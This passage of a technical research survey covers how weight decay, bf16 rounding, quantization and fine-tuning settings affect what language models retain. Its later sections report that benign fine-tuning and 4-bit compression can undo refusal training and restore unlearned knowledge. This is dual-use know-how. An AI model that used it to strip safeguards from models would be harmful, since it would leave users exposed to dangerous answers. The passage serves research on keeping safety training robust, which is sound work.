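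These estimates are heuristic. They assume that forgetting is always at least as fast as the shrinkage, an assumption the team tested only in the small model. Early data can also influence the final weights indirectly, because the first updates change the weights at which later updates are computed. This effect can outlast the first updates' direct contribution. Later training also renews knowledge that the text keeps using, such as grammar, but not the answer to a benchmark question that never appears again. If decay weakens the model's grammar, the loss rises and the next gradients restore it.

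Benchmark questions are also a poor stand-in for dispositions such as honesty or a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Bordt and colleagues tested only questions that appeared word for word in the training data, and they warn that other kinds of text, such as random strings, may fade differently. A disposition usually comes from many different examples, often spread over a long stretch of training. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, questions spread as evenly as possible over the run left a stronger trace than those clustered at the beginning or the end. Developers also usually train refusal after pretraining, when learning rates are low. At the fine-tuning rate in the table above, an update would take a million steps to lose 63% of its direct weight.

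Longer pretraining tends to increase the share of a run that fades. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, searched for the best weight decay at many training lengths, using a model with 51 million weights. Their fitted rule sets the timescale at the peak learning rate to an eighth of the run for a model trained on 20 tokens per weight, and to a sixty-fourth for one trained on 1,280. The timescale still grows in steps, but only by a factor of 8 while the run becomes 64 times as long. Wang and Aitchison's rule would keep it at a constant share of the run. The rules may differ because Wang and Aitchison's experiments made several passes over limited data.

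Everett and Qiu also tested weight decay that falls during training in proportion to $1/(t_0+t)$, where $t_0$ is a constant. With a constant learning rate, an old update then fades as a power of the training time instead of exponentially, so more of the early updates would survive. This schedule had little consistent effect on AdamW's final loss and made Muon worse in long runs, though it helped a newer Adam variant whose momentum has a growing memory. They did not measure whether it helped models retain early data.

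### Where in a run data is best remembered

If early updates fade and late ones are small, the model should best remember data it saw somewhere in between. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested finished models on their own training batches and plotted the loss against when each batch appeared. The loss was lowest at a point before the end of training, because updates made at a learning rate near zero hardly change the model.

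The timescale set by weight decay largely determined the shape of this curve. Large changes to Adam's own two decay constants made little difference, even when the researchers removed momentum altogether. But the weighted sum predicted the curve well only with an extra factor that discounts early data. If $u$ is the fraction of the run completed and $c(u)$ is the weight that the sum gives to updates from that point, the predicted loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

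$$1 - \sqrt{c(u)}\;u^m$$

A larger $m$ means early data count for less. The fitted value was higher with more data per weight and with shorter timescales. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that an early update loses value because it suited weights the model no longer has. This fits Bordt and colleagues' finding that forgetting happens faster than the shrinkage.

The curve also showed where to put valuable data. Bergsma and colleagues trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens, of which 5 billion came from a mixture rich in code. Each model got this mixture in a different tenth of the run. With each of three learning-rate schedules, the loss on code was lowest when the mixture came in the tenth where the curve was lowest. For the schedule that cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the run, the best position was before the cut.

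The same reasoning may explain why, in Meta's experiments, training on school mathematics problems at the very end of pretraining helped Llama 3 8B but not the 405B model. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that this final phase lasted only about three steps for the larger model, at learning rates below 0.000001, so the data could hardly have affected it. The larger model may also have had less to gain from school mathematics.

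Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, followed individual documents instead of batches. They reran the last pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, in which the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 23,852 steps, and inserted thousands of documents absent from the original run. They compared the two runs and corrected for changes in the log-probability of similar documents that were in neither run. The table shows the resulting increase in the inserted documents' average log-probability per token.

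| Time of insertion | Gain soon after insertion | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% |

The early documents lost about four-fifths of their effect, but examining only the finished model would not reveal this, because multiplying the two columns gives a final gain of about 0.018 in both rows. The true loss is probably larger, because the first measurement came nearly 500 steps after insertion on average. The match between the two rows also depends on this learning-rate schedule.

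Weight decay can account for only a minor part of that fading. Even if the stage had started at OLMo 2's default peak learning rate of 0.0004, with the usual weight decay of 0.1, its earliest updates would have kept more than 60% of their direct weight. Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the full official post-training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and two rounds of reinforcement learning. On average, 89% of the documents' remaining effect survived.

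Traces of training order can outlast much later training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on six datasets in turn, whose internal activations revealed the order of training. After the model was trained further on all six datasets mixed together, a simple classifier could still tell data from different stages apart with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence of retained knowledge, but it shows that a later stage does not simply replace an earlier one.

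### Weight decay and later trainability

Weight decay in pretraining also affects how well a model learns afterward. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026; not the Han group that studied rare tokens) pretrained models of up to four billion weights with different decay settings and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including reasoning, common sense and safety. On the reasoning tasks, the best pretraining decay was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 for a model trained on 140, compared with the usual setting of 0.1.

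Those settings did not always give the best base model. At 140 tokens per weight, increasing the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A decay of 1.0 also beat the default after fine-tuning, though it lowered the base model's average accuracy on general benchmarks from 61% to 56%.

Part of this benefit could come from fine-tuning steps that are larger relative to the weights. By the formula of Kosson and colleagues, raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 eventually makes the weights about 3.2 times smaller, so the same step changes them about 3.2 times as much in relative terms. Han and colleagues found smaller weights at higher decay. But when they repeated the fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets at three learning rates spanning a factor of six, models pretrained with higher decay still did better, even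 with each model at its own best fine-tuning settings. Step size is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In models pretrained with higher weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify topic and sentiment from the internal representations. These models' attention matrices also used fewer directions, and the gap between their loss on training text and on new text was smaller, which suggests that they had memorized less. The researchers note that these are correlations.

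A model that learns more easily may also forget more easily. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on reasoning and measured the change in their general benchmark scores, the more trainable models sometimes lost more, though they also tended to finish with higher scores. In the safety task, higher weight decay during pretraining also helped models learn from a few hundred to 2,000 examples to avoid harmful answers. The task did not test whether models kept that behavior during further training, which is what matters to someone who fine-tunes a released chat model.

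Changing weight decay during fine-tuning seems to matter much less. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that tuning weight decay had a minimal and noisy effect on the new-task loss. Mixing in old data reduced forgetting significantly, as did introducing some of the new data earlier in training. The weak effect of decay is unsurprising when each step shrinks the weights by about one part in a million, which a 16-bit number format can round away.

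## Low-precision weights and lost updates

The bf16 format keeps only two to three decimal digits, so adding a small update to a weight can leave it unchanged. If a run stores its weights only in bf16, rounding can erase most of its updates. The model then learns less and often forgets less, so a rounding problem can look like good retention. Rounding can also undo training when a developer converts the finished model to a smaller format.

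### One weight in bf16

A bf16 number has eight significant binary digits. If a weight's absolute value lies between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$, the neighboring bf16 values are $2^{e-7}$ apart. Ordinary rounding picks the nearest value, so an update $\Delta$ has no effect when

$$|\Delta| < \tfrac12 \times 2^{e-7} = 2^{e-8}$$

This threshold is between 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight.

| Weight | Gap to the next bf16 value | Updates smaller than this disappear |
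|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.000031 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0.00024 |

If a bf16 weight of 0.01 receives an update of 0.00001, about the largest Adam usually makes at a learning rate of 0.00001, the weight doesn't change, because the update is less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values near 0.01. Each later update of that size is lost in the same way, so the weight is still 0.01 after 100 of them. With an fp32 master copy, the 100 updates add up to 0.001, so the copy reaches 0.011 and the bf16 version used for computation follows it in about 16 increments.

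Rounding therefore holds back large weights more than small ones. At this learning rate, a weight of 0.001 can change while weights of 0.01 and 0.1 stay the same. If the optimizer applies weight decay as a separate step, rounding stops the decay almost entirely for weights of any size.

With a master copy, rounding only delays small updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this delay in five language models during reinforcement learning on mathematics. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. The models still learned, because the master copy accumulated the small updates until they were large enough to change the bf16 values.

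Rounding a finished fp32 model for release happens only once, after all the updates have accumulated. A weight that moved from 0.01 to 0.011 during training keeps nearly all of that change, but one that moved by only 0.00002 returns to its starting value.

### Robot models trained without a master copy

Leaving out the master copy saves memory, and some training software omits it by default. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, examined 12 public codebases for robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe stored the trainable weights in bf16 without a master copy. Five of the nine train mainly LoRA matrices, at learning rates high enough for full-sized steps not to be lost to rounding. The other four train full weight matrices and are more likely to lose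 updates.

Users can easily miss the problem. From reading the code, Singh first judged the default settings for the SmolVLA model to be safe, but at run time 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights were in bf16. Software for unlearning (training a model to lose chosen knowledge) has similar defaults. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, found that five of seven public codebases trained without a master copy on a single GPU. One of the five does keep a master copy when training on several GPUs, so the same settings can give different results on different hardware.

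Singh fine-tuned SmolVLA and a larger model, π0.5, on simulated tasks, both with and without an fp32 master copy of the weights. The runs without one followed the recipe in LeRobot, a popular codebase, and stored most of the trainable weights in bf16.

| Model | Learning rate | Success, mostly bf16 | Success, fp32 copy | Final loss, mostly bf16 | Final loss, fp32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 | 59.3% | 69.5% | about 0.3 | 0.26 |
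| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| π0.5 | 0.000025 | 89.0% | 97.7% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The drop in task success was hard to predict from the loss curves. At its lower learning rate, π0.5 reached a loss of 0.25 without a master copy and 0.19 with one, but without the copy it completed only 5% of the tasks instead of 81%.

Every 100 steps, Singh also counted how many weights an update had left unchanged. In runs without a master copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights in every count. Singh had expected rounding to erase far fewer updates at SmolVLA's default learning rate of 0.0001, because only 12% of the model's weights were too large for an update of that size to change. But most Adam updates are much smaller than the learning rate, so they can fail to change smaller weights too.

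These results probably overstate the harm in a well-tuned run. At the lower rates, even the models with a master copy had not finished learning. SmolVLA's 10-point gap at the default rate shrank to 4 points when the robot replanned every 10 actions instead of every 50. Singh compared the two kinds of storage at the same learning rate, so a higher rate might have made up for some of the lost updates. Singh cites a small language-model experiment in which fp32 storage gave a lower held-out loss than bf16 storage at rates of 0.00005 and 0.0001 but a higher one at 0.0002. One would expect this pattern if bf16 storage acts like a lower learning rate.

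### How many weights move

In language models, the share of frozen weights depends strongly on the learning rate. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained a model with half a billion weights for 600 steps, with and without an fp32 master copy. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of weights that never changed in the runs without a master copy, and the distance between each model's final and original weights as a percentage of the length of its original weight vector.

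| Learning rate | Never moved, bf16 | SFT distance, bf16 | SFT distance, fp32 copy | DPO distance, bf16 | DPO distance, fp32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 99% | 0.019% | 0.13% | 0.0023% | 0.032% |
| 0.000005 | 90–91% | 0.39% | 0.60% | 0.059% | 0.29% |
| 0.00005 | 36–46% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

The bf16 updates were also less effective for their size. Shiromani measured each update's leverage, which is how many times more it changes the model's next-token probabilities than a random change of the same length does. Leverage is closely related to the curvature $\kappa$ in the forgetting formula. At equal distance, leverage was 1.8 to 7.3 times lower without a master copy.

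Both effects reduce the change in the model's predictions, which is proportional to leverage times squared distance in the second-order approximation. For SFT at a learning rate of 0.000005, the final leverage was 8.0 with a master copy and 2.5 without one. Together with the distances in the table, this implies that the run with a master copy changed the model's predictions on a mixture of web, chat, mathematics and code text nearly eight times as much as the run without one. A difference this large could easily be mistaken for a difference in forgetting, although Shiromani did not compare the runs at equal learning.

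Rounding can also mislead researchers who study weight updates. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports that in its first round of experiments, which used bf16 weights, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, making the measured update an artifact of rounding. With fp32 weights, almost every weight changed.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Rounding explains much of the apparent sparsity of updates in reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared the bf16 weights of models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8% of them unchanged, and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. The paper counted a weight as unchanged only if its bf16 value was identical. A fixed threshold, such as the 0.00001 used by Mukherjee and colleagues, is unreliable because the gap between adjacent bf16 values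 depends on the size of the weight. A weight of 0.001 can move to the next bf16 value and still change by less than that threshold.

Developers usually choose low learning rates for reinforcement learning because larger steps destabilize it. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that these rates make most updates too small to change a bf16 weight, and they cite a study in which weight changes were no longer sparse when training ran entirely in fp32. Almost all the weights also changed in Shiromani's short reinforcement-learning runs, which kept a master copy of the weights.

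Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sparse updates help reinforcement learning preserve old abilities. This explanation is weaker if the sparsity comes mostly from small steps and a coarse number format, because the small steps are then the more likely reason for any reduction in forgetting. A weight that looks unchanged in bf16 may also have moved in the higher-precision master copy, and that change can still affect later training.

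### When lost updates look like retention

Without a master copy, lowering the learning rate shrinks each update and also causes more updates to be lost to rounding. In Shiromani's DPO runs, cutting the rate from 0.000005 to 0.0000005 reduced how far the weights moved about 9-fold with a master copy and 26-fold without one. A researcher comparing these two rates without a master copy could attribute a drop in forgetting to the learning rate alone when it came partly from rounding.

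*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for the combined effect. Let $k$ be the number of blocks in a model and $\phi(\eta)$ the share of updates that survive rounding at learning rate $\eta$. To first order, the progress per step is proportional to

$$k\,\eta\,\phi(\eta)$$

With a master copy, the surviving share $\phi$ is 1, so the learning rate must scale as $1/k$ to keep progress constant. With direct bf16 updates, $\phi$ grows roughly in proportion to $\eta$ over the range studied, so progress scales roughly as $k\eta^2$ and the learning rate must scale roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Going from 10 blocks to 40 would mean dividing the rate by four with a master copy but by about two without one, so a rate tuned for one kind of storage may be wrong for the other.

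Runs compared at equal new-task loss may still not be equivalent. Storing weights in bf16 allows mainly the small weights to move, so the model has to reach the same loss through a different set of changes than it would with higher-precision weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether those changes harm old abilities more or less.

### Direct measurements of retention

The most direct evidence comes from unlearning, where researchers routinely test both the knowledge they want to remove and the knowledge they want to keep. Yuan and Yuan trained models with GradDiff, which raises the loss on unwanted text while lowering it on text to be kept, and with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely than under a reference model.

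They changed only how the optimizer rounded each new bf16 weight. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighboring values at random, with the closer one more likely, so the result is correct on average. In the example above, an update of 0.00001 would move the weight by the full 0.000061 gap between values about one time in six. Over 100 updates, the expected movement is 0.001, the same as with a master copy.

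The table gives scores on the unwanted facts (lower is better) and on the facts to be kept (higher is better). All runs used a learning rate of 0.00001.

| Model and method | Unwanted, nearest rounding | Unwanted, stochastic | Kept, nearest rounding | Kept, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 14% | 3% | 84% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GradDiff | 2% | 0% | 54% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, NPO | 50% | 6% | 52% | 89% |
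| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GradDiff | 68% | 0% | 86% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, NPO | 47% | 6% | 49% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, GradDiff (4 of 64 layers) | 58% | 8% | 60% | 41% |

As expected, nearest rounding left more of the other knowledge intact in the two Qwen models trained with GradDiff, but largely because unlearning had stalled. In the other four comparisons, nearest rounding removed less of the unwanted knowledge and also damaged the other knowledge more. One possible reason is that the training also includes examples of what the model should keep, and rounding may erase the small corrections that protect those facts. Yuan and Yuan did not test this explanation.

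They also varied the learning rate and stopping point for Qwen2.5-1.5B with GradDiff and compared the models after compressing them to four bits. Some of the best tradeoffs came from stochastic rounding and others from nearest rounding at a higher learning rate. Most of these runs used a single random seed, and unlearning is an unusual kind of fine-tuning, but the result is a reason not to assume that bf16 storage either prevents forgetting or causes it.

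The precision of Adam's stored averages mattered much less than how the weights were stored and rounded. When Yuan and Yuan trained Llama-2-7B to forget news articles, switching these averages from bf16 to fp32 raised the score on retained knowledge only from 40.9 to 41.5, and about 17% of the weights moved in both cases. The retained score was 36.6 with stochastic rounding, which moved 92% of the weights, and 38.7 with an fp32 master copy of the weights.

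This is somewhat surprising, because bf16 can also distort the averages. With a decay constant of 0.999, each step shrinks the old average of squared gradients by 0.1%, which is usually too small a change for bf16 to represent. The average can then rise but hardly ever fall, which would shorten later steps. With a constant of 0.95, the problem nearly disappears. In Singh's simulation at that setting, storing the averages in bf16 changed Adam's mean step by less than 0.2%.

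### Training in eight and four bits

Studies of even lower precision contain few clean measurements of forgetting. *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes how a high learning rate can hide the effect of precision. The researchers continued training a model with a billion weights on web text, in bf16 and with simulated 8-bit arithmetic. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the 8-bit models scored only 2% to 3% below the bf16 model, because all of them had forgotten roughly equally. The bf16 model scored 26.7% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, but 43.4% when trained at a rate of 0.00001. Against that better baseline, the loss from 8-bit training was much larger than it had seemed.

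*When Less is More* (Zhang, 2025) reports a benefit from low precision. Zhang trained language models on a sequence of tasks in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats while replaying some old examples. The 16-bit model did best on the first task, but the 8-bit and 4-bit models scored 8% to 15% higher on the last one. On code generation, the 4-bit model scored 40% and the 16-bit model 20%. Zhang suggests that rounding noise keeps the model from fitting each new task too closely.

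Those scores measure how well the models learned later tasks, not how well they retained earlier ones. Zhang also says that low-precision models need less replay for comparable retention, but recommends replaying 10% to 20% old data for them on mathematics and code, compared with 5% to 10% in general. The evidence that low precision itself prevents forgetting is therefore weak.

Other researchers have tried to make training work without a master copy, but they measured only learning. *M+Adam* (Liang, Loeschcke and colleagues, 2026) adds a second update to Adam that grows with the size of the weight, so that large weights keep moving. The ordinary update is still needed near zero and when a weight has to change sign. The method improved pretraining with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights in models of up to a billion weights. Because it makes large weights move again, it could also increase forgetting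 in fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test this.

### Rounding a model for release

A developer can train with a master copy, measure the result in fp32, and then release a bf16 model that behaves differently. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B to lose its ability to write Perl. The training made the model less likely to produce correct Perl solutions, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved bf16 copies than in the fp32 originals.

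The measurement came from one random seed and the first third of training, when the weights had changed little. Proud and Fram also ran the saved copies with lower-precision arithmetic, so rounding the stored weights may not explain the whole difference. A follow-up test with four methods was inconclusive.

Rounding can erase a large share of weight changes with little effect if the larger ones remain. In Shiromani's re-run of a published DPO stage with a master copy, rounding the finished model returned 48% of its weights to their starting values but changed the update's leverage by only 3%.

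Ternary language models, in which each main weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale, are more fragile. Fine-tuning adjusts a more precise hidden value for each weight, and the ternary value changes only when the hidden value crosses a threshold. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, found that three developers' export procedures round the hidden values to bf16 before converting them to ternary, which can return a hidden value that has just crossed the threshold to its starting point.

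The researchers fine-tuned one such model, Falcon-E-1B, on school mathematics at a low learning rate and then exported it. Rounding reversed 96% of the changes from zero to +1 or −1. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 0.8% when answers had to follow the required format, but only to 47.1% when grading used the last number in the answer. Most of the loss was in formatting, and much of the mathematical ability survived. A test that checks only for correct answers could miss a similar loss of behavior.

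The effect depended on the training recipe. Exporting made no detectable difference to accuracy at Falcon-E's documented learning rate, which was 160 times higher. In a related experiment, Sahai and colleagues trained another ternary model, BitNet 2B-4T, with its hidden values stored only in bf16. Training changed none of its ternary weights, yet its accuracy under the strict format rose by 56 points. The gain must have come from changes in other parts of the model, so a model can behave differently even when its main weights stay the same.

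### Compressing a model to four bits

Many people compress models further to run them on smaller machines. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested how this affects unlearning. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's usefulness, models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits.

A small change spread over many weights can survive rounding to 4-bit values. Suppose those values are 0.01 apart and every weight rises by 0.0001 before rounding. About 1% of the weights will cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.01, so the average weight still rises by about 0.0001.

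Yuan and Yuan argue that training without a master copy prevents this averaging. At a learning rate of 0.00001, bf16 rounding leaves nearly all weights above about 0.004 unchanged. If the largest weight in a group is 0.1, a simple 4-bit format rounds everything below about 0.007 to zero. The weights that changed in training therefore become zero whether the model is compressed before or after the update.

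Their experiments on the news articles fit this account. After unlearning, the models scored 0 on a test of how much memorized text they reproduced. Compression to a 4-bit format raised the score to 30 in models trained with nearest rounding, but only to 0.1 with stochastic rounding and 0.5 with a master copy. Those runs had unlearned more than intended, so Yuan and Yuan repeated the test with checkpoints from earlier in training. Compressing these checkpoints raised the score by 25 points for nearest rounding and by 2 points for either alternative.

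Part of the difference comes from update size, since updates were smaller with nearest rounding. To separate the two causes, the researchers trained a model with a billion weights entirely in fp32 and let only selected weights change. 4-bit compression restored 26 percentage points of the unwanted knowledge when only weights near zero could change, and none when the same number of randomly chosen weights could change.

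Compression can also reverse accidental forgetting. In Llama-3.1-8B trained with GradDiff and nearest rounding, compression raised the score on unwanted facts from 2% to 63% and the score on facts to be kept from 54% to 84%. Both scores rose because compression moved the model back toward the original. Yuan and Yuan also found that compression partly undid a short training run on refusal templates in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the problem also affects training that isn't meant to remove facts.

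Some updates are less fragile. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method that changes a model's internal representations, and tests it by training models in bf16 and then compressing them to eight and four bits. The removed knowledge did not consistently return at either precision, though 4-bit compression made the models somewhat less useful in general.

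## Effects on refusal and other safety behavior

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. Gentler training settings prevent much of this, just as they help preserve general ability. But they can make the model less useful on harmless prompts, and they help less when the training data contain harmful advice.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca. Another language model judged its answers to harmful requests, and the share rated unsafe rose from 6.2% before fine-tuning to 75.4% after. Training the model on 10,000 additional refusals beforehand did not prevent this, as the same 100 examples then raised the unsafe share from 0% to 59.6%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics problems also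 substantially weakened refusal in two models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

However, the training in Guo and colleagues' experiment was harsh. The table shows unsafe answers and scores on the MMLU knowledge test. The model scored 68.6% on MMLU before fine-tuning, and guessing gives 25%. ASAM is a variant of the sharpness-aware method described earlier, used here during fine-tuning.

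| Method | Unsafe answers, 100 examples | Unsafe answers, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

With full fine-tuning, the model lost nearly a third of its margin over guessing after 100 examples and almost all of it after 5,000. Few developers would release such a model. LoRA did far better on both measures, but the researchers did not compare the methods at the same level of learning, so LoRA may have preserved refusal partly by learning less.

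### Tuning the training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings cause much of the damage fine-tuning does to safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and tested it on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. After fine-tuning with standard settings, the model gave harmful answers to 15.96% of the requests.

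The team then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data, and gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several batches before each step to mimic a larger batch. Their best settings cut harmful answers to 4.62%, or 24 requests. GPT-4o also scored the model's usefulness from 1 to 10 on a separate set of questions, giving it 4.89 with these settings and 4.46 with the standard ones.

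The researchers trained the runs with smaller steps for longer because smaller steps slow learning. Models with similar usefulness could then differ greatly in how often they gave harmful answers, so a developer who checks only usefulness can't tell which settings preserved refusal. At a learning rate of 0.00005, models often gave harmful answers no matter how long they were trained. Guo and colleagues used the same rate for full fine-tuning, which may explain part of the collapse they saw.

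Kim and colleagues also tested two smaller models. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that drew harmful answers and the score on a set of complex but harmless prompts. "Averaged" refers to a weight-averaging method that the next subsection describes.

| Model | Harmful, standard | Harmful, tuned | Harmful, averaged | Harmless prompts, standard | Harmless prompts, tuned | Harmless prompts, averaged |
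|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 88.6 | 80.0 | 87.6 |
| Phi-3 | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 82.9 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

Tuning helped all three models refuse harmful requests, but it also lowered their scores on harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points, possibly because the models also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The improvement was smaller on WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are harder to recognize, and the tuned models still gave harmful answers to between 49% and 67% of them.

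The main percentages come from keyword matching, which counts an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. This method would count an apology followed by dangerous instructions as safe, and a harmless answer without one of these phrases as unsafe. GPT-4o also rated the harmfulness of Llama's answers from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 1.59 with standard settings to 1.34 with tuned ones. Both measures improved with the tuned settings, but neither gives an exact rate of harm.

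The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the settings. After training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of instructions and answers, the same Llama model gave no harmful answers. With 50,000 ORCA examples, the rate of harmful answers was 0.19%, compared with 18.46% for about as many Alpaca examples. A figure for how much "benign fine-tuning" weakens refusal therefore means little without the name of the dataset.

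Kim and colleagues used AdamW throughout, so their experiment does not show whether the type of optimizer matters. Qu and colleagues compared Adam with Muon but did not measure refusal. Testing this would require fine-tuning the same chat model with both optimizers and comparing refusal at equal usefulness.

### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues' own method keeps a running average of the weights during fine-tuning. If $\theta_t$ is the weights after step $t$, the average $\bar\theta_t$ is

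$$\bar\theta_t = \mu\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,\theta_t$$

and it starts from the original chat model. With Dolly, this cut harmful answers to 2.70% in the main comparison, with a usefulness score of 4.33. It needed no safety data. Adding refusal examples to the training data, a more common remedy, gave 4.81% and a usefulness score of 4.30.

The formula does not fully explain this success. The 2.70% result used $\mu = 0.25$, so the original weights' share of the average after $t$ steps is $0.25^t$, or about one in a million after ten steps. The average should then behave almost the same as the latest weights. The procedure may differ from the formula, perhaps by mixing the original weights back in at each step. Raising $\mu$ to 0.4 removed all harmful answers but lowered usefulness to 3.29.

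In a simpler version that is easier to interpret, the researchers averaged a fine-tuned model with the original after training. Harmful answers became rarer as the original's share grew, falling to about 3% or less when the two models were weighted equally, while usefulness stayed fairly steady. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, the same operation reversed much of the forgetting but also lost some of the new learning. A similar loss may have gone unnoticed in the safety experiment, because usefulness was measured on general questions, many of which the original chat model could already answer.

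Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of the original model. Refusal disappeared by a standard deviation of 0.004, while usefulness declined only slowly as the noise increased. Refusal is therefore less robust than general ability, at least when the weights change in random directions.

### Curvature around refusal

The forgetting formula at the start of this report offers an explanation for that fragility if its curvature is computed from a loss measured on refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea using the Fisher information matrix instead of the Hessian. The Fisher matrix describes how strongly small weight changes alter the model's probabilities. (This is not the Springer group that studied overtraining.)

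In their measurements, most of this curvature lay in a small number of directions. A harmless task might be expected to miss them, since a model has billions of other directions in which to move. Springer and colleagues argue that training can still bend toward them. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta(t) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H_{\text{new}}\,g + \dots$$

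where $g$ is the new task's gradient at the start, $H_{\text{new}}$ is the new task's own curvature matrix, and $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. If $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, the first term does no harm. The second term can still point into them. Its size grows with $t^2$, and the damage grows with the square of that, or $t^4$.

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows the effect. Let the new task's loss be $-x-xy$ and the refusal loss be $50y^2$, and start both weights at zero. Training on the new task at first changes only $x$, which doesn't affect refusal. As $x$ grows, training also changes $y$, which reaches about $t^2/2$ after time $t$. The refusal loss is about 0.00125 at $t=0.1$ and sixteen times as much, about 0.02, at $t=0.2$.

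The fourth-power law could explain why refusal seems to hold and then fails suddenly. However, it applies only early in training and assumes that the original model is already optimal at the safe behavior. It also predicts the same damage if the learning rate is halved and the number of steps doubled, since $t$ is unchanged. Rofin and colleagues instead found that lower rates preserved more general ability at equal training loss. AdamW also does not follow gradient flow, and because it enlarges small gradients, its updates might enter sensitive directions from the first step.

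Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two models on several datasets and had another model rate their answers to AdvBench for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not test the fourth power directly.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
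| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |

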